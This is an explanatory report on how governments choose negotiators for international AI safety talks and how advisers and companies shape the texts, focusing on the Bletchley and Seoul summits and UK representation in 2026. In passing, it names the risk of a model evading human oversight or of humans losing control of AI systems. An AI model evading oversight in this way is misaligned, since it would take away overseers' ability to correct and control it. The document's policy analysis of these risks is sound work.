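# Who represents governments in international AI safety negotiations, and how outside experts shape the results

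## How governments choose a negotiator and what advisers may do

In international AI safety negotiations, governments try to agree on how to handle the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments held their first summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They have also negotiated through the United Nations, the Council of Europe and a network of testing bodies, and the United States and China have held direct talks on AI.

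The people who have represented governments in these talks include a technology investor, a career diplomat, a president's special envoy, a treasury secretary and a laboratory scientist turned official. The choice is hard because few people both understand the models and have the authority to commit a government. Governments try to fill the gap with advice from academics, nonprofits and the companies that build frontier AI. But a few firms control much of the computing power, money and expertise, and Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

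### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

How much formal authority a negotiator needs depends on the kind of text the governments want. A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on duties under international law. A declaration is a public statement that governments agree on but that creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or a government that no court can enforce as such.

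Most agreements between governments on frontier AI are not treaties. In September 2026, for example, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger controls. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it when the Dutch government published it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and three weeks later Komaitis put the number of countries at more than 30. The signatories want mandatory testing of models before release and are open to a new international oversight body, but their signatures do not oblige them to introduce either.

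### Who can bind a state

For treaties, the rules are in Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the agreement that codifies how states make treaties with one another. Article 7 covers three acts:

- adopting the text, when the negotiating states settle the wording;
- authenticating the text, when they fix that wording as the definitive version, typically by signing or initialling it;
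- expressing consent to be bound, when a state accepts the treaty's duties, either by signature or by a later step such as ratification.

A person can perform any of these acts for a state by producing full powers, a formal document in which the state authorises that person to do so. The document is not needed if the states' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to dispense with it.

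Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act involved in concluding a treaty without a document granting them full powers. The head of an embassy can also adopt the text of a treaty between the home country and the host country without this document, as can a state's accredited representative to a conference or international organisation for a text adopted there. But ambassadors and accredited representatives normally need full powers to sign a treaty in a way that binds the state.

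The list in Article 7 leaves out most of the people who handle AI. A minister for AI, a treasury secretary, a president's special envoy and the director of a testing institute would all ordinarily need full powers to sign a treaty. If one of them signed without authority, the signature would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it. But Article 7 does not regulate the bargaining itself, so a government can let a scientist negotiate a treaty clause as long as someone with authority adopts and signs the result.

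A declaration needs none of this, because it binds nobody. But it can be hard to tell a declaration from a treaty, since a text's title does not settle its legal status. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is preparing guidance on the question. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional conclusions in June 2026. Under these conclusions, a text's status depends on what the participants intended. An express statement that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though other clauses can contradict it. Without such a statement, all the relevant elements are considered together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. Fife pointed to a case between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice found that a document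 labelled a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

The same draft covers texts that ministries, agencies and territorial units such as cities adopt with foreign counterparts, so two AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could adopt a joint statement themselves unless their own countries' law prevented it. The committee deliberately excluded private bodies, so a company that signs a document at a summit makes a voluntary commitment and does not become a participant in an agreement between states.

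The commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, cautioned in a 2024 United Nations report that non-binding texts may have legal effects and that international law may apply to them in some respects. For example, according to Fife, a non-binding agreement can count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined. This is one reason government lawyers read declarations closely.

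A leader who only wants a declaration can send almost anyone. Donald Trump made Jeff Landry, the sitting governor of Louisiana, his special envoy to Greenland. The limits on such a choice are political, because the other side has to be willing to deal with the person. After Landry's appointment, the Danish foreign minister said he would summon the American ambassador, as The Independent (Uganda) reported in *Denmark to summon U.S. ambassador over appointment of special envoy to Greenland*.

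### Forms of appointment

Five forms recur in AI negotiations. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; countries differ in the details.

| Form | Who appoints | Who instructs | Who pays | To whom the person answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Head of government or president | The leader or cabinet | The state, as a ministerial salary | The leader and, in parliamentary systems, parliament |
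| Ambassador | Head of state or government, usually on the foreign ministry's advice | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry | Foreign minister |
| Special envoy | A leader or a minister | Whoever made the appointment | Varies: a salary, another employer or nobody | Whoever made the appointment |
| Sherpa | The leader who will attend the summit | The leader, often through a private office | The leader's office or the official's home ministry | The leader |
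| Head of delegation | The ministry in charge of the subject, or the foreign ministry | The ministries concerned, in a joint mandate | The home ministry | The responsible minister |

A negotiator's mandate sets out what to offer, accept or refuse. Ministers have the most freedom because they help write their own mandates. In July 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Kanishka Narayan a senior cabinet post as the country's first AI minister, in charge of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, according to Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026). Such a minister can settle points during talks that an official would have to refer home. Ministers who negotiate on AI do not always have AI in their job title. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns at a meeting of economic officials led by the US treasury secretary and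 a Chinese vice premier, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

Ambassadors know the procedures and the other delegations, but they seldom specialise. A country's permanent representative to the United Nations (UN) may deal with AI one week and peacekeeping the next. The permanent representatives of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the UN's 2027 dialogue on AI governance, according to EconoTimes (*South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026).

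"Special envoy" is the least informative of the five titles because it can mean a president's personal negotiator or something close to a goodwill role. South Africa's special envoy for technology and AI, the digital education advocate Mariéme Jamme, is closer to the goodwill role. ITWeb, in *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026), describes the position as honorary and non-executive. The Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities announced the appointment. Jamme is to be the country's "global representative" on technology diplomacy, but nothing in ITWeb's description lets her commit the government to a text.

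A sherpa negotiates a summit's text on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet. Sherpas are effective because they have access to the leader, so other governments assume they know what the leader will sign. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped prepare the Bletchley summit for the British prime minister, had this authority without having been a career diplomat. In treaty talks such as those at the Council of Europe, governments typically send a head of delegation instead. Heads of delegation work more slowly and with more paperwork, and several ministries may have to approve a change of position.

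### Standing technology envoys

Some governments have created permanent posts for technology diplomacy so they don't have to find a new person for every meeting. Denmark created the first in 2017. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, argued that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", as The Local reported in *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). He gave the post to Casper Klynge, then ambassador to Indonesia. The second holder, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, came from outside the diplomatic service. She was 33 and had spent three years at the World Economic Forum, according to CPH Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020).

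Denmark's tech ambassador represents the country to technology companies, much as an embassy would to a foreign government, and also works on technology rules in the European Union, NATO and the United Nations. The staff includes technology specialists and career diplomats, and AI governance is part of the daily work, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and technology ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its annual retreat. The first ambassador worked from Silicon Valley, but the ministry later moved the base to Copenhagen. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador explained in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that technology policy now reached far beyond the American West Coast and that Denmark needed to work more closely with its European partners.

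Meldgaard left in August 2026, after six years, to become commercial director of the quantum company Sparrow Quantum (Computerworld, *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er*, 2026). It is unclear who holds the post now. The office looks secure. An organisation chart that the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) issued that month lists the "Techplomacy" unit among the ministry's ordinary units, next to the one for security policy, and such units do not normally close when their head leaves.

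The American equivalent did not last as long. Secretary of State Antony Blinken set up a special envoy's office in January 2023, as the U.S. Department of State announced in *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). It reported directly to the secretary and was responsible for coordinating competition with rivals and cooperation with allies on technologies such as AI, according to the department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*. Seth Center, the acting envoy, was a historian by background but had led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to Constellation Research's *Seth Center*.

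In April 2025 the next secretary, Marco Rubio, proposed a reorganisation of the department that left out the envoy's office, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. That July the department fired all five of the office's civil servants. A few diplomats stayed on with no clear future, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The office appears to have closed at that point.

Part of the envoy's office's work passed to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the State Department formally launched in March 2026. Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the bureau, and one of its five offices deals with "disruptive technology", including AI. The bureau reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Officials say it will concentrate on threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, as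 Security Today reported in *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026), whereas the envoy's office was also responsible for cooperation with allies.

David Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, has already criticized the staffing, telling Computer Weekly that career diplomats will "handle the negotiations beautifully, but the system is still going to crash". His complaint is about the expertise-authority gap. Governments can respond by hiring a mixed staff, as Denmark has, or by bringing in outsiders when a negotiation needs them.

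### How outsiders take part

Outside experts get closest to the negotiations by joining a national delegation. A professor or company engineer on a delegation hears the private discussions and may know the government's mandate, which gives them a large advantage over experts outside it. But they can speak only when the head of delegation allows it, and they must defend the government's position even when they disagree with it.

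A nominated expert has more freedom. A government puts a scientist forward for a panel or a report, and the scientist writes on the evidence without taking instructions. The government influences the work mainly by choosing the person. Governments also hire advisers who never enter the negotiating room. For example, the European Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, to advise it on AI, as Computerworld reported in *Danske Jim Hagemann Snabe, der er tidligere global topchef for SAP* (2026).

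Observers are organizations, often nonprofits or industry associations, that may attend a negotiation but may not vote or block decisions. They can often speak, and each forum's rules determine whether they can also submit written proposals. Delegations can exclude observers from the hardest bargaining by moving it to a smaller meeting.

Drafting the text can matter more than holding any of these seats. Everyone else has to amend what the drafter wrote, and a delegation can press only so many objections. A host government or secretariat may ask an outside expert to write the first draft, and the expert's name never appears on the final text.

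Diplomats classify conversations held away from the negotiating table by who is present. Track 1 means officials only. Track 1.5 brings officials and outsiders together, with the officials usually speaking in a personal capacity. Track 2 consists of outsiders alone, such as scientists from two rival countries. Because nobody in a Track 2 meeting can commit a government, participants can try out ideas that an official could not safely mention. Those ideas have an effect only if somebody passes them on to officials.

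Finally, an outsider, usually a company, can sign the agreement itself. Signing gives companies unusual leverage over the wording, because they can refuse to promise anything they do not already intend to do.

### An invented example: one sentence on model testing

Suppose a government is hosting a summit and asks a university researcher to draft a sentence for the declaration. She writes:

> Developers must submit every frontier model to independent testing before release and must not release a model that fails.

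The draft goes to officials in the technology ministry, who could drop it without telling her. They keep it, but change "must" to "should", since a declaration cannot impose duties. The economics ministry, worried about domestic companies, has the second half removed. The sherpa receives this:

> Developers should submit every frontier model to independent testing before release.

The sherpa could also leave it out. He decides to include it in the draft he circulates, and the other governments' sherpas respond. One comes from a country with no testing body and dislikes "independent". Another has a mandate to refuse anything that resembles a licensing system. After two calls they settle on:

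> Frontier models should undergo appropriate testing before release, including independent testing where possible.

Each sherpa now takes the text to their leader, who can approve it, send the sherpa back to reopen the sentence, or refuse to sign the declaration. The host's prime minister approves it along with eleven other paragraphs.

The researcher had no vote at any stage, but she could have telephoned the sherpa, asked a friendlier delegation to defend the word "independent", or complained to a newspaper. Only the timing, "before release", and a weakened reference to independence remain from her draft. A reader would need all three versions to see this, and governments seldom publish their drafts.

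### Four questions for each negotiation

The same four questions apply to a summit, a treaty conference and a private dialogue:

1. Who appointed the negotiator? An appointment notice usually answers this, and it often shows who gave the instructions as well.
2. What could the negotiator commit to? For a treaty, Article 7 and any full powers give the legal answer. For a declaration, it depends on the mandate, which is rarely public, and on how far the leader trusted the person.
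3. Who advised the negotiator? Delegation lists, observer lists and acknowledgements name some of the advisers. Private contacts leave fewer traces.
4. What in the text can be traced to the advice? The best evidence is a dated draft or proposal whose wording reappears in the final version. A participant's own account is weaker, since people tend to remember their influence generously, and a mere resemblance between advice and text is weaker still, because several advisers may have asked for the same thing.

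## The Bletchley summit of 2023: the Prime Minister's two representatives

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to host the first international summit on AI safety. On 10 August the government named the two people he had chosen to prepare it, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black. Clifford was the chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies and connects them with investors. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. Black had been the UK's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser, and was on leave from the civil service as a fellow at the University of Oxford.

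The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* describes both men as "the Prime Minister's representatives", with the task of rallying "leading AI nations, companies and experts" behind a shared approach to the risks. Sunak had in effect addressed the gap between expertise and authority by appointing two people. Clifford knew the technology and many of the people building it, while Black knew how leaders' texts get negotiated.

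They started without a date or a guest list for the summit, as Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement. It was also unclear who in government was in charge, what the summit should produce, how civil society would take part and whether China could come. Clifford told Sandle and Coulter, in *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit*, that he wanted countries to agree on what the risks were but did not expect them to copy British policy.

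### A short appointment

Much of what is publicly known about the negotiation comes from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Commons hearing on 8 November, six days after the summit. Clifford appeared with Emran Mian, a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Clifford was describing his own work and would not discuss what individual governments had said in closed sessions. His evidence is therefore a better guide to how the UK organised the talks than to what each government wanted.

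Clifford had joined the department about ten weeks earlier, in a post that was always going to end with the summit, and that Friday was his last day. He told the committee that he and Black had both been "hauled in from outside". When Dawn Butler MP asked why he was not joining the UK's new AI Safety Institute, he answered, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders." He was about to catch a train to hand over to the French team, whose government was due to host a later summit.

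Another MP, Aaron Bell, asked whether the job should be permanent, since more summits would follow about every six months. Mian said the department had not decided. He thought the first summit had needed an exceptional push because the UK was the host and nobody had held such a meeting before. The drawback of a ten-week appointment is that the person's contacts leave with them. Clifford thought the civil servants who had worked with him would make up for this, and called them probably the best qualified in the world on the international side of AI.

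Butler also asked whether the Bletchley Declaration was binding. "It is not a treaty," Clifford said. That meant neither he nor Black needed full powers. Their authority came from Sunak, who, according to Mian, had put a great deal of his own time into the summit. The August announcement stated their goal but not what they could concede.

### Defining frontier AI

According to Clifford, the meaning of "frontier AI" was contentious before the talks began. The governments settled on a definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. The second category would include, for example, a system that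 only designs proteins but could help someone make a toxin.

This definition shifts as the best models improve, instead of setting a fixed threshold such as an amount of computing power used in training. That keeps it from going out of date but leaves unclear which models it covers at any moment. The ambiguity matters little in a text that imposes no legal duties, though a regulator would need a more precise definition.

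In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK used a very similar definition in its discussion paper on frontier AI, published on 25 October, a week before the summit. The declaration repeats the UK's phrases, with the words on narrow AI inserted in the middle. This is good evidence that language from companies reached the final text, but not that any company lobbied for it, since British officials may have borrowed a definition already in circulation.

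### Which sessions China attended

The UK invited China and then divided the summit so that China would be in some sessions and not in others.

| Session | Who took part | Main result | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November, open discussions | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Bletchley Declaration | Present |
| 2 November, chaired by the prime minister | Leaders of "like-minded" countries and heads of AI companies | Voluntary plan for testing models | Absent |
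| 2 November, chaired by the technology secretary | Ministers from all the countries | Agreement to support a scientific report | Present |

Bell told Clifford that he was puzzled by the press coverage, some of which suggested that China had refused to accept model testing. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the UK had never meant to include China in that session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the European Union.

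Clifford gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two reasons for the split. The first was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and western ones did not serve customers inside it, so he saw them as being "in two separate universes". The second was that the testing would be intrusive, and the UK wanted to discuss it only with countries that shared its values and had long worked with it on security.

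The security argument is stronger. Governments were planning to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they had no cooperation with China on such work. The commercial argument was already weak in 2023, because Alibaba had released the weights of a language model that August for anyone in the world to download.

Clifford had dealt with the Chinese government himself and done "some track 2 work" during the preparations. He thought China's domestic controls on AI were stricter than anything in the West, partly because the state restricts speech. He did not expect China ever to come under the same testing regime, but hoped the standards might converge.

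The split let China take part in the declaration and the scientific report while keeping the most sensitive subject among allies. It also meant that the summit's only agreement with companies on testing did not cover Chinese developers.

### Who came for the United States and China

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke on stage at Bletchley. Her department was about to set up the American AI safety institute, so she represented the part of the government that would do the technical work. Clifford's team had talked to the White House and the Commerce Department every week during the preparations, and every day towards the end.

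Vice President Kamala Harris also came to Britain, and gave a speech in London about the American institute on 1 November, the day the summit opened. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, noted that her topics included guidance on discrimination by algorithms and on labelling AI-generated content. This was a broader idea of AI safety than the summit's focus on catastrophic risk. She joined the leaders' session the next day.

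China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister from its science and technology ministry rather than its foreign ministry. He was senior enough to endorse a declaration but ranked well below the leaders in Sunak's session.

### What the governments signed, and what they left open

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that companies developing frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response.

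Getting the United States and China to sign the same description of these risks was an achievement, and Clifford presented it as one. But he acknowledged that the UK had to keep the text "relatively high-level". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear a total of five times, and the governments twice noted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could sign without planning to change any of its laws.

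Clark asked which points had been hardest to agree on. Clifford named three "big unanswered questions".

The first issue was open-source models. Supporters of open release want others to be able to inspect and adapt powerful systems, so that a few American companies do not control them. Opponents worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it. Clifford said the issue had come up both in the discussions and in the negotiation of the text, but the declaration does not mention open source.

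Governments also disagreed on what "safety" should cover. The summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, but some participants wanted to count bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects as safety problems too. The negotiators compromised by including an early paragraph in the declaration that lists human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that need attention and calls them all "critically important". A later paragraph covers frontier AI and its "particular safety risks".

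Clifford's last theme was the divide between what he called "AI takers and AI makers". Very few companies could afford to train the largest models, and he said all of them were in the United States, London or China. Delegates asked where that left the global south and whether such concentration was right. In the declaration, governments supported helping developing countries build their own AI capacity but did not address market concentration.

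The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) includes more ambitious ideas. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or should test models while they were still in training. A chair's summary is the host's own statement, so the UK could include these proposals without every delegation's consent, and they were not binding on anyone.

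### Ian Hogarth's taskforce

The technical advice came mainly from a taskforce inside the government, chaired from mid-2023 by Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor. The taskforce received £100 million for its first two financial years and later became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth recruited researchers from universities and companies, and Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that recruitment had gone better than officials had feared.

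Hogarth also assembled an advisory board, which included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers. The government got to know Bengio through the board and then asked him to lead the scientific report. Clifford was the board's vice-chair, so he negotiated for the prime minister while helping to oversee the body that supplied the evidence.

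The taskforce shaped the discussions more visibly than the text. Its staff opened each roundtable by presenting their early findings. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to a user whose messages suggested they were working class. Mian said openly that much of the research had not been peer reviewed. Still, many ministers were probably seeing for the first time what government researchers could find in these models, just before they debated the risks.

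The government used outside organisations for some of the technical work. Mian described them as "quite a small set of organisations", some of them quite small themselves. In September 2023 the taskforce named ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, along with the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and the security company Trail of Bits. The field was so small that the same people often had more than one role. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the research centre that ARC Evals was then part of, and he also sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

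### The complaint that civil society was shut out

In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories argued that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and had given too much weight to large technology companies and speculative future risks. They wanted attention to harms already happening, such as unfair decisions about jobs, credit and policing.

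Butler put the complaint to Mian at the hearing. Mian replied that the press had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups interested in present harms and technical groups interested in existential risk. Companies also worked on bias, he said, and some so-called long-term risks might arrive soon. He noted that the government had published the list of civil society organisations that attended. Before the summit, officials had also taken part in events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association.

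Mian's answer refutes the claim that civil society was absent, since civil society leaders were among the summit's roughly 150 participants. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about influence. The ministers' session on the second day was for countries only, and invited groups had little chance to change the declaration during a day of roundtables, because governments adopted it that same day. An event at a learned society is also not equivalent to a seat on the taskforce's board.

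The committee brought out one detail that supports the critics. In the same year that it created a board on frontier AI, the government abolished the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on subjects such as transparency in the use of algorithms. Mian thought this was just because the members' terms had ended. Clark remarked that it is normal to replace people when that happens.

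It is hard to say whether the protest changed the declaration. The paragraph on fairness, privacy and bias covers much of what the letter's signatories cared about. But the letter was published very late, and several governments wanted a broad definition of safety for reasons of their own.

### Funders and companies

Critics also asked who was paying for the expertise. Politico reported in September 2023 that people with links to effective altruism had gained influence over Sunak's AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement seeking the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given grants to the Center for AI Safety and Christiano's research centre. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

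Critics worry that if one funder supports both the groups that warn about a risk and the groups that measure it, a government may mistake a single school of thought for independent agreement. However, very few organisations in 2023 could test a model for dangerous abilities, so almost any government would have ended up with a similar list of organisations, and a grant does not dictate a finding. The critics had a reasonable case about the range of advice Sunak was hearing, but nobody has traced a particular clause of the declaration to a funder.

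The MPs did not ask about philanthropic funders. Clifford did respond to the charge of regulatory capture, that companies were shaping the rules in their own interest. He accepted that there were "lots of reasonable critiques" of how closely governments had to work with large companies. But he argued that the summit had spared small firms and put the burden on the most powerful developers, who would have to open their models to testing.

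This is a good answer to the fear that big companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow, but it does not address the government's dependence on those companies for access to their models. The arrangements were voluntary, and Clifford conceded that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

### What was known about Clifford's interests

When the UK government announced Clifford's appointment, it named his company and his post at ARIA, and said his work for the prime minister would be separate from his ARIA role. It also advertised his background, calling him "one of the only private sector representatives" to take on a diplomatic role of this kind. The announcement did not list his investments or explain how he would handle a conflict between the summit and his firm. He may have made a fuller declaration privately, as people who take government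 posts often do.

Clifford told the hearing that his day job was helping entrepreneurs build technology companies, "primarily in AI". He said he would help the AI Safety Institute in any way it asked, as long as this was consistent with his responsibilities to his shareholders. Clark opened the session by disclosing that he had once worked with Mian, but no MP asked Clifford which AI companies he or his firm had a stake in.

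The question would have been worth asking because Clifford defended a policy that suited start-ups. He praised the government for concentrating its scrutiny on the largest general-purpose models and leaving alone the companies that build products on them. There is a sound public-interest argument for that policy, and nothing suggests he adopted it for private gain. But without a list of his holdings, an outsider cannot judge how much he or his firm stood to benefit.

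More was public about Hogarth's investments. In April 2023 he wrote in the Financial Times that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and was an investor in Anthropic. When he took over the taskforce, the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that made foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The announcement of Clifford's role gave the public nothing similar to check.

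Clifford returned to private life only briefly. In July 2024 a new Labour government asked him to write a plan for using AI to help the economy, and for some months in 2025 he was the prime minister's adviser on AI.

### Henry de Zoete and the Seoul texts

South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. This time one of the UK's two lead negotiators was Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete* calls the role "sherpa". De Zoete had led the government's overall approach to AI at the time of Bletchley and set up the AI Safety Institute.

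Like Clifford, de Zoete came from the start-up world. He had founded a technology company, sold it to a listed firm and become an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. He also knew government well, having been a political adviser in the education department and spent four years on the board of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK's representative was now someone who already worked for the prime minister every day, rather than a temporary outsider.

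The governments produced two main texts. One was the Seoul Declaration, which leaders from ten countries and the European Union adopted on 21 May. The same group had joined Sunak's closed session at Bletchley. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, a broader agenda than Bletchley's, and supported cooperation between their AI safety institutes.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a second statement the next day that was more specific about danger. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, before the following summit in France. Companies made separate promises.

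At Bletchley, the UK got China to sign a general text. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the more detailed text agreed there, although it is not clear that the detail was the reason.

### Who speaks for the UK in late 2026

De Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024, when Sunak lost power. He is now one of two directors of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has reorganised the government around AI and abolished the department that ran the Bletchley summit.

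Several people now share the work that Clifford and Black once did:

- Burnham makes the case to other leaders himself. He wants to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.
- Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, speaks for the government at ministerial level. In Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised the AI Security Institute a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.
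- Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who once directed the AI Safety Institute, runs it, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.
- The AI Security Institute keeps up technical contacts abroad, including with the United States and China, according to Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

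Jade Leung, who held the post closest to de Zoete's old one, stepped down as the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor "in due course". Burnham was still looking for one in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

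Even so, technical advice reaches the prime minister quickly. On 29 November the institute's directors warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office (2026), *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

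Advice also came from outside the institute. The MP who had questioned Burnham about AI wrote that many of the principles were already in a parliamentary report from two weeks before (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Both documents may have mattered, but Burnham quoted only the letter when he set out his position.

Burnham hopes other countries will sign a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the G20 summit. It would call for human intervention, the reporting of AI incidents and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It is unclear who will negotiate the wording with the other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both China and the United States, so the negotiator will face the problem Clifford had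 with China, and perhaps a similar one with the United States.

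## The Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice: companies as signatories

Only governments were parties to the Bletchley Declaration, so companies could only advise on it. Companies are signatories to other agreements on frontier AI, and governments need their consent to the wording. The first of these agreements came on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies then made a longer set of promises in Seoul in May 2024, and in 2025 many of the same firms signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

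### The testing agreement at Bletchley

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine developers had agreed to the testing plan. Seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments to the White House that July. The UK added Mistral, a French company focused on open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. The other parties to the plan were the ten countries and the European Union that took part in Sunak's closed session.

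According to Clifford, the companies agreed to let governments, including national security bodies, test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The statement the UK government published is weaker and does not commit any company to hand over a model. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test models, and governments acknowledged their "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place.

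Clifford may have been thinking of separate deals. Three leading developers had promised the UK taskforce access to their models that summer, and officials were still negotiating the contracts, which he called "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets and security questions.

He did explain what kind of access the UK wanted. Officials would test a model in the form the public would get. If a company planned to offer only a chatbot, they would test the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, officials would test that too. If the company planned to release the model openly, they would need the full model. The UK did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of systems that companies meant to keep closed. The companies also agreed not to use the testers' inputs in later models, which matters if those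 inputs reflect secret knowledge about weapons.

Clifford admitted that the parties could withdraw at any time. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four leading developers had still not given the UK's institute access to a model before release.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Most of the best-known American developers signed, as did Mistral, Canada's Cohere, two South Korean companies, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

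Because the Seoul commitments were voluntary, the Chinese company Zhipu could sign them even though its government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day. It is unclear whether Beijing approved.

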